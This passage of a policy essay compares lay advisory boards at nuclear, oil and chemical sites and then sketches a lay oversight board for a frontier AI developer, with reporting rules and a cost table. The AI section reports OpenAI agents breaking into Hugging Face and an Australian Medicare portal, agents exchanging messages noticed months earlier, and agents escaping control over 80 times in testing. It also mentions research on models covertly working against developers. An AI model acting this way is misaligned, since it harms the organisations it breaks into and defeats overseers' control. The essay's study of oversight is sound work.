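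The Alaska council has done some studies with the oil companies and others alone. The joint study of escort tugs led to tighter rules, while Alyeska still disputes the council's separate estimate of vapour emissions. This suggests that it helps to agree on data and methods before anyone knows the results. However, companies can choose which joint studies to join, and they may pick subjects on which they are already willing to change. The tug study also began within a few years of the Exxon Valdez spill, when the companies were under much more pressure. And the council's own 2023 safety assessment led Alyeska to make corrections after the company's internal reviews confirmed the problems. A board can therefore succeed with a study its sponsor did not agree to, at least when the sponsor can check the findings itself.

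At Elmira, two committees with the same formal position dealt with the same plant. They differed mainly in their members and how they worked. The company praised the first but found the second adversarial, so it began looking for other people to consult. This suggests that a company can bypass a committee it cannot dismiss, but the evidence comes mainly from the plant's manager and the first committee's former chair. The second committee also had less to change, because the direction of the clean-up was already set when it began.

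Comparing the old and new Hanford boards reveals little about influence so far, because the new board has no record of advice yet. On 1 October 2026 the Department of Energy changed the board's size, membership, selection process and the agencies it advises, all at once. If the new board proves less critical, nobody will be able to tell which change was responsible. The restructuring mainly shows how little security the old board had. As its sponsor, the department controlled the appointments and the charter, and it could restructure the board despite its 32 years of work and a signed agreement with two regulators.

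The department had done something similar in 1997, when it restructured the board at Los Alamos and took sole charge of choosing the members, according to the 1999 evaluation for the U.S. Department of Energy. By the end of 1998 it was sharing that task with the board's chair.

### Money, information and competence

A resource is not necessary if even one board changed a decision without it, and not sufficient if even one board had it and changed nothing.

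Money was neither necessary nor sufficient for a board to change a decision. The Shell panel got the asphalt removed without a research budget, and the Cambridge board relied largely on its members' time and on scientists who came to testify. The Alaska council receives more than $4 million a year and still cannot make Alyeska test the terminal's liners using the council's preferred method. But money matters more when a board wants to challenge a calculation. The Rocky Flats board could not have produced its own soil limit without the department's $500,000.

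Information is harder to do without. The San Onofre panel could not ask about the stuck canister until a worker mentioned it. A board can sometimes collect its own information instead of relying on the sponsor's, as the Alaska council does when it tests mussels for oil, but only about things an outsider can measure. Nobody outside the department and its contractor could have measured the cost of the Hanford treatment plant. Information is not enough either. Managers at the Sybron chemical plant were surprised by how little their panel asked about emissions.

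Every board that changed a major technical decision had some source of competence, though not always its own members. The Fernald and Rocky Flats boards hired experts. In Cambridge, the members who knew little about bacteria could compare one scientist's answer with another's. Nevada's board had a cheaper arrangement, a technical assistant who summarized and explained the main issues. But competence is not sufficient. The Hanford board asked good questions about the tank-waste contract, and the department went ahead anyway.

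A board with money can therefore buy competence fairly easily, but only some of the information it needs. Competence helps members notice what a briefing leaves out, but it doesn't give them the missing document. A board negotiating its terms should probably prioritize guaranteed access to information, because that will be the hardest resource to replace.

A 2005 comparison of the Energy Department's boards with the Army's, by Judith Bradbury and Kristi Branch, provides some evidence on all three resources. Tuler attached it to his comments on boards at closing reactors. Both programmes followed the recommendations of the Keystone committee. The Energy Department's boards had their own budgets, usually had professional facilitators and typically received documents when the regulators did. At one of the seven Army boards in the study, all the members shared a single copy of a document.

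Members of most Energy Department boards believed they could influence decisions at their sites. At six of the seven Army boards, members agreed that their effect on the Army's environmental decisions was very limited. This difference is suggestive, but it rests on members' opinions. Bradbury and Branch also warn that they designed the two sets of studies separately and could not draw conclusions about causes.

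The boards also differed in legal form. The Army's boards had no charter under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so their members could comment only as individuals. They had less reason to settle their differences, and the Army had no formal recommendations to answer. The Energy Department's boards were chartered under the Act, which may burden a local board with paperwork but allowed them to send written advice as a group. Members said the department had to reply and explain any refusal.

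### An outside body with power

Most of the larger changes involved a fourth factor, an outside body that could act on the advice. The Cambridge council could pass an ordinance. The EPA and Colorado had to consent to a new soil cleanup level at Rocky Flats. Ohio oversaw waste disposal at Fernald, where residents had already shown that they would sue. By contrast, the Energy Department could largely choose Hanford's contractor by itself, and a chemical company could usually ignore its panel without anyone's permission.

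Some board members told Bradbury and Branch that only the courts could hold an agency to account, and that regulators had the most direct route to the courts.

A board does not always need outside power to change a decision. Shell removed its asphalt, and Alyeska began correcting its safety weaknesses, without any reported order from a regulator. Both companies could see the problem for themselves once someone pointed it out, and neither had to reverse a major plan. It is much harder to find a board that made its sponsor abandon an expensive plan when no outside body could intervene.

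Involving a powerful outside body is not enough unless that body has power over the particular decision. Regulators sat as ordinary members of the Army's boards and worked better with them than with the Energy Department's boards, yet most of the Army's boards reported little influence. Hanford's regulators had little power over the Energy Department's choice of contractor. In Alaska, the state set a deadline for inspecting the liners but left Alyeska free to change the method.

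When a regulator is involved, it is also harder to tell what the board contributed, because the regulator might have demanded the same change without any advice. Suppose the chance of a stricter limit is 0.9 if the board mattered. If it did not, the chance is 0.3 where the sponsor decides alone and 0.7 where a demanding regulator must agree. A stricter limit is then 3 times as likely if the board mattered as if it did not in the first setting, but only about 1.3 times as likely in the second. Boards may have the most influence where a regulator must agree, even though that influence is harder to prove there.

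### Research across 239 cases

*The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2000) is the largest comparison of public participation in environmental decisions, and it covers far more than lay boards. Beierle screened more than 1,800 published case studies and selected 239 from the United States since 1970. Just over half were about advisory committees, and the rest about public meetings or negotiations. Researchers read each study and scored over 100 features of the case, usually as low, medium or high. They trained until pairs agreed on two-thirds of the scores, and left their least certain judgements out of the analysis.

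The study had enough evidence to rate outcome quality in 172 cases, and 117 scored high. A case could score high because its decision cost less than a likely alternative, because the decision left some participants better off and none worse off, or because participants contributed useful information or ideas. This result is reassuring for anyone who worries that residents make technical decisions worse.

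Beierle's study is weaker evidence of what lay people can do, because many of the participants were not strictly lay people. In about 40 per cent of the 112 cases with enough evidence on participants' knowledge, most participants had substantial technical ability. In another 45 per cent, at least some did. Beierle thought the term "lay public" best fitted the remaining 15 per cent.

Beierle also scored the technical resources available to participants, including their training and access to information and experts. These scores correlated only weakly (0.22) with the quality of outcomes. In some cases, people with good training or advice had little effect because the process gave them little say. This supports the conclusion from Hanford that competence is not enough.

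Processes that sought consensus did better overall, but much of the difference comes from formal negotiations, which scored well, and public meetings, which scored badly. Among advisory committees, 37 of the 54 that sought consensus (69 per cent) had high-quality outcomes, compared with 26 of the 41 that did not (63 per cent). This gap is small enough to be due to chance.

Beierle and Cayford (2001), in *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation*, used the same cases to assess how well public participation met five goals: bringing public values into decisions, improving those decisions, resolving conflict, building trust and educating people. Consensus-seeking committees, which they grouped with negotiations and mediations, did better than other processes on all five. But the benefits went mainly to the people taking part. These processes consulted the wider public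 less than others did, and their participants were less representative of it.

Some groups also reached agreement by avoiding the hardest disputes. Of the 73 consensus-seeking cases that resolved a conflict, 36 per cent did so partly because certain people were absent or certain issues were not up for discussion. The Hanford board, by contrast, kept its dissenters in the dispute over grouting and gave no advice.

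Outside power can block a board's advice as well as enforce it, and an agreement within a small group can fail when other people get a chance to fight it. Near Rochester, New York, an 11-member task force agreed on a plan to control deer, and the state adopted it. Opponents obtained a court injunction that delayed the plan, and someone later left fake pipe bombs at two households that supported it.

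The survey has several weaknesses as evidence of influence. Scorers often had to compare a decision with a vaguely described alternative, and 72 of the 172 outcome ratings rested on a single criterion. The scores can also be no better than the original case studies. Beierle's example of a cost-effective decision comes from Fernald, and he takes the department's estimate of the saving from an article by the board's own chair.

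A good recommendation may also never be carried out. In a study of planning around the Great Lakes, Beierle and a colleague found no consistent link between good participation and whether the plans were carried out. In *Democracy in Practice*, their book on the 239 cases, Beierle and Cayford name the participants' motivation and the agency's responsiveness as key factors in success. Responsiveness is plausible as an explanation but close to circular, because a responsive agency is by definition one that takes notice of what participants say.

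### The National Research Council's review

The National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) reviewed the wider research literature on whether participation achieves what people want from it, and under what conditions. Its panel of specialists concluded that participation improves the quality of federal environmental decisions and their legitimacy among the people affected when agencies do it correctly, but can reduce both when agencies do it badly.

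A conclusion about participation "when done well" is useful only if people can recognise good practice before they see the results. The review offers some tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking* quotes the review's requirement that agencies have a "commitment to use the process to inform their actions", and its warning that the power to define the questions is critical. The agencies at Hanford already had a great deal of that power before 2026, because they drafted the board's yearly work plan.

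The panel also found that how people run a process matters more than its format, which fits the contrast between Elmira's two committees. But much of this evidence comes from government agencies, which must answer to legislatures and often to courts. A private company faces some of the same pressures only when it needs a permit or has broken a law.

### Which boards get written about

Researchers have written little about most boards. The military had more than 300 boards by 2000, and Bradbury and Branch's comparison covers seven of the Army's. Burton counted about 375 chemical industry panels, and the EPA's guide describes four of them. People tend to write about a board because it won something or because its sponsor dismantled it, so boards that met for years without incident are probably under-represented. Bradbury and Branch mention Energy Department boards, including those at Pantex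 in Texas and Monticello in Utah, whose members could not agree on goals and got little further than procedure. Many such boards disbanded without achieving much, and a list of famous cases would omit them.

Beierle tried to measure this bias. He flagged 118 cases whose authors had been closely involved or had picked the case to illustrate success or failure, and compared them with 87 that had neither problem. About 73 per cent of the flagged cases that he could rate had high-quality outcomes, against 68 per cent of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison covers only published cases, so it can't detect a general tendency to ignore dull or failed boards.

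Boards also tend to follow disasters and scandals, as they did in Alaska and at Fernald. Sponsors are then under pressure from regulators, courts and the press, and would probably have changed some practices without a board. Even without such pressure, a site that has just had its worst year is likely to do better in the next one. Comparing a site before and after its board began will therefore tend to overstate the board's effect.

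Many of the evaluators also had ties to the sponsors or the boards. The Energy Department studied its own boards, and the Alaska council wrote accounts of its own work. The National Research Council did its review at the request of the EPA, the Energy Department and the Food and Drug Administration, all of which had an interest in the answer. Beierle's survey is an exception, since the National Science Foundation paid for it, but some of the case studies it relies on came from participants or agency staff.

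The findings still have some value despite these ties. In 2003, the department's own evaluators reported that people doubted its commitment to the boards, a finding the department had no reason to want published. The ties matter more for favourable claims that nobody else has checked, such as how much money a board saved or how many of its recommendations the sponsor carried out.

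## How a lay board at a frontier AI developer would differ

Nearly all the evidence about how a lay board might work at a frontier AI developer comes from physical sites, and some of it applies poorly to AI. An AI model can reach people anywhere and may be obsolete in months, whereas a weapons plant has a fixed boundary, neighbours and long-lasting waste.

### Whom the board would speak for

The Department of Energy could identify the public affected by Fernald by where people lived. An AI model can affect people who use it, people who compete with it for work, and people who have never heard of it but whose computers its agents break into. A board of San Francisco residents would not have represented the organizations affected by two incidents in 2026, in which OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of the Australian government.

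This makes the Alaska council's method hard to copy. Its 19 member organisations cover most of the people who would suffer from a spill in the Sound, but nobody could draw up a similar list for a product with users all over the world. An open vote would probably work no better. Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies, but Frazier notes that the experiment failed because turnout was low. Choosing members by lot, as public panels do, is more promising because it needs no list of interested groups. But members chosen this way do not report back to an organisation. They are also less likely to know something about the hazard that the experts have missed, as the tribes at Hanford did.

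Data centres, where companies train and run their models, do have neighbours. A panel like those at chemical plants could deal with noise, water use and power use, and residents would have some leverage whenever the company needed a permit. Frazier wrote in June 2026 that public opposition to data centres was growing, which gives developers much the same motive that chemical companies had. It is unclear whether any frontier developer has set up a standing community panel at a data centre. Such a panel would help the neighbours, but it would not replace a board for the whole company, because living beside a data centre gives people no special stake in what the models trained there can do.

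### Models that change between meetings

Developers were already updating their models almost weekly when Ball (2025) argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the individual model was the wrong thing to regulate. At that pace, a board that met monthly would have about four new versions to consider at each meeting, and one that met every three months, like the San Onofre panel, would have 13. The attack on Hugging Face took about two and a half days, so it would have ended before most boards could schedule a meeting.

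A lay board therefore can't review models one by one. Ball would have overseers look at the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, similarly recommend continuous monitoring and certifying a developer's processes, because a certificate for one model on one date soon becomes outdated. A lay board following this approach would advise on standing rules, such as who can halt a training run and how soon the company must warn outsiders when its agents have entered their systems. The Cambridge board played much the same role for P3 experiments.

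### Secrets and the people allowed to see them

Commercial confidentiality hampered the boards at the nuclear sites more than classification did. An AI developer can have good reasons for both kinds of secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of its computing power, is commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says the same information may also be evidence of how dangerous a model is. Everything the San Onofre panel heard was public, and an AI company would tell a lay board very little under that rule.

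In autumn 2026 two developers began using embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company with some of an employee's access. At Anthropic, six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have company computers and office space. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, still needs permission to publish.

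OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

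These terms are better than those of the previous summer. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. But the new terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised on 12 September. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

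Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI linked the November programme to its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The kind of institutional memory that the nuclear boards provided could be useful at an AI company after only two months.

A lay board could rely on embedded evaluators for much of what its members were not allowed to see, provided the evaluators' contracts let them brief the board. Members would then have to trust conclusions without inspecting the evidence, as most of the Alaska council did after the joint tanker study. This is a drawback, but it is better than depending on the company's own summary.

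Employees will matter at least as much as they did in Valdez and at San Onofre, because outsiders can see so little of an AI company's work. They may also be harder to reach. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A board that relied on staff to come forward would need to give them a protected way to do so.

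### Few specialists and no agreed calculation

A lay board at an AI company would have far fewer independent reviewers to choose from than the Rocky Flats board had. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit carried out the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, spending six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as "significantly worse" than human researchers'. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, quotes the researchers' admission in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

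Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams of examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

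Many of the available specialists also have ties to the developers. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but leave even fewer specialists available. The supply should grow, since Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI. Nguyen and colleagues compare evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

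At Rocky Flats, anyone who accepted a dose limit and a set of assumptions could work out a soil level by division. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that no accepted method exists for measuring loss of control over an AI model, or how far AI has begun to improve itself without human help. Even a board with a good specialist, then, could not get a firm number from an independent study of those risks to set against the company's. Such a study could more easily establish whether the company's monitoring was switched on, whether staff followed the rules, and who knew about a problem and when.

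Residents chosen by lot can judge whether a company kept a promise, or how much risk outsiders should bear for a faster release. They can't tell whether a model learned to deceive its testers, but on technical disputes they can do what the Cambridge residents did and put one specialist's answer to another. Their lack of expertise is most serious for early warnings. If OpenAI had told a board in May that some of its test agents were exchanging messages, the members might not have seen why this mattered. That is a good reason to give lay members technical staff rather than replace them with experts.

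### Who could make the company listen

Frontier AI developers in the United States have signed a promise, which is a weak substitute for the regulators and the city council that backed the more successful boards. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board of directors that receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It names no common auditor and sets no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains.

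A lay board could still benefit from the directors' committee. The committee's members can see what managers see and can give instructions, so advice addressed to them would at least reach people with power, a route that a plant manager's panel lacks.

State law is binding, but it is unclear how much auditing it will produce. Khan examines OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal legislation, which builds on three state laws. California's SB 53 was in force by then. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a Mondaq article of April 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It is unclear whether Illinois's SB 315 has taken effect. OpenAI's plan would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Khan notes that the auditor would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but not whether its public reports are complete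 or its redactions are fair. The plan would also override the state laws, possibly years before the federal system was ready to replace them.

Other bodies may follow. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body that would test models for up to 30 days before release. Nguyen and colleagues want such a body to reserve seats for public interest organisations. Donald Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, without giving names or explaining how it would work. The government's new Super Intelligence Force is to report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That deadline would fall in early February 2027.

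For now, the strongest outside pressure on AI developers comes after harm has occurred. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and asked a court to order changes. He alleges that the extent of the risk is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has been transparent and that every major developer has the same problem. No court has ruled. A lay board's published advice could help an attorney general, who, unlike the board, can go to court. But that would give the company's lawyers a reason to keep awkward facts from the board.

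Elected governments, not a lay board, should make decisions that bind a company, such as whether it may release a dangerous model, because fifteen people chosen by lot have no mandate to settle that for everyone else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has raised the idea of letting existing democratic institutions shape the rules that models follow, but Frazier reports that Amodei doubted whether legislatures could manage such a technical task. Khan argues that governments should build their own expertise instead of ratifying what companies propose.

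An advisory board would not have to compete with government, because a state could create a lay board for AI and turn its advice into law, as Cambridge did for genetic research. The danger is that a company will set up a board by itself and then cite it as a reason no law is needed. Trump has already described the accord as "self-policing".

### Two incidents under three rules

A board's knowledge of the 2026 incidents would have depended on the rules for informing it. The rules might let the company choose when to brief the board, or require it to report every incident within, say, 72 hours of discovery. They might also give the board the right to commission its own review.

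OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and announced this the next day. But employees had noticed the agents' messages in May.

The other incident involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to Australia in September. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This is probably the same incident.

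| Rule | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings at the company's discretion | Probably 21 July, along with everyone else | Probably September or later |
| Notice within 72 hours | By 23 July, or in May if the rule covered warning signs | Within three days of OpenAI's discovery in August |
| Right to commission a review | Late August or later, unless a warning in May had prompted one | Autumn, or earlier if a review of the first break-in had looked for others |

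The board would have learned nothing new about Hugging Face from a 72-hour rule that covered only confirmed attacks, because OpenAI went public within a day of its finding. The useful information was two months older. To get it, the board would have needed a rule that covered agents acting outside the limits set for them, whether or not they had harmed anyone. The 72 hours would also have to start when an employee first recorded the problem, not when managers finished deciding what it meant. Otherwise a report could be late because managers first judged it unnecessary, as happened at San Onofre.

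A broad reporting rule would produce many reports. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If those cases had been spread over a year, the board would have received more than one a week, and its staff would have had to decide which ones deserved the members' time. The wording would also cause arguments. Khan notes that a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A contract with one company could avoid some of this by listing the reportable events.

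The right to commission a review would have been of little use on its own in the spring, because the members would not have known what to ask about. It might have mattered if the board had also been warned in May. METR published the outside investigation on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's announcement. If the board had heard about the messages on 31 May and a review of the same length had started at once, it would have finished on 6 July, five days before the attack. This assumes that the reviewers were already under contract, that they understood what they were seeing and that OpenAI acted on their report within days, and any of these assumptions could have failed. After the attack, a board could have commissioned an investigation with more than six days on site and asked the investigators to cover what managers had known in May.

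The notice rule makes the most difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI knew about the access for some time before it told Australia, and the board would probably have known then too. Even a member without technical training could have asked the obvious question of whether anyone had told the Australians. OpenAI may have had good reasons to wait, such as confirming what its models had seen, but it would have had to explain them to someone outside the company.

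### An illustrative board

The board described here is an untested illustration. It has 15 members, ten from the United States and five from other countries where many people use the company's models. An outside organisation chooses them by lot and draws a reserve list at the same time, so that the company can't weaken the board by leaving seats empty, as happened at Hanford. Members serve three years and may serve a second term, which preserves some institutional memory without letting anyone stay for decades. The company may object to a candidate only because of a conflict of interest or a specific security concern, and an arbitrator rules on the objection. Only the other members can remove a member, and they need cause and ten votes to do so.

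The board hires five staff: a director, two technical analysts, a lawyer who also receives concerns from employees, and an administrator. It chooses its reviewers and keeps them under contract so that they can start within days. The company must give them the access that METR has at Anthropic. The company also pays five years of funding into a trust in advance. The board's contract covers both funding and access, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, so that the company can't quietly withdraw either.

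Information falls into three classes, and most of it is public. Members may see the second class, such as an incident that outsiders could still exploit, but must keep it confidential for up to 90 days. Only the reviewers and the technical staff see the most sensitive details, and they tell the members what they concluded and what they left out. The arbitrator settles disputes over redactions. Khan found that OpenAI's federal plan gave no one this job.

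The company must answer the board's advice in writing within 30 days, or within five if it concerns a current incident, and give reasons for anything it rejects. The answer also goes to the directors' committee that the accord calls for. The board publishes both the advice and the answer, but it cannot stop a release.

The company could use even a board like this to deflect criticism. When California sued, OpenAI's spokesman listed the independent reports the company had published among the steps it had taken since the attack. A panel of ordinary citizens would serve this purpose even better. The contract could forbid the company to claim the board's support without publishing the full advice, and members could always contradict the company in public. But if they had known about an incident and were not allowed to mention it, their silence would look like approval once the news came out.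 The 90-day limit is therefore one of the most important terms in the sketch, and people offered a seat without one would have good reason to refuse.

The table gives a yearly cost. All the rates are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Members' pay | 15 people, 150 hours each at $40 an hour | $90,000 |
| Staff | Two analysts at $400,000 and three others at $200,000, including overheads | $1,400,000 |
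| Independent reviews | Three, each taking 12 person-months at $50,000 a month | $1,800,000 |
| Travel | Two meetings in person at $4,000 a member | $120,000 |
| Lottery and training | Fixed sum | $100,000 |
| Secure office, arbitrator and insurance | Fixed sum | $400,000 |
| **Total** | | **$3,910,000** |

Unlike most lay boards, this one pays its members, because otherwise some people chosen by lottery couldn't afford to give up the hours. Its annual cost would be slightly less than Alyeska paid the Alaska council in 2025, and the five-year trust would need about $20 million. Anthropic's planned spending on evaluation with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, so the board would cost about 2 per cent as much. If specialists charged twice the assumed rate, the board's annual cost would rise to $5.7 million, still less than 3 per cent of that spending. A frontier developer could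 easily afford this, but it would be much harder to find qualified people to provide 36 person-months of work a year who don't work for the company or hope to.
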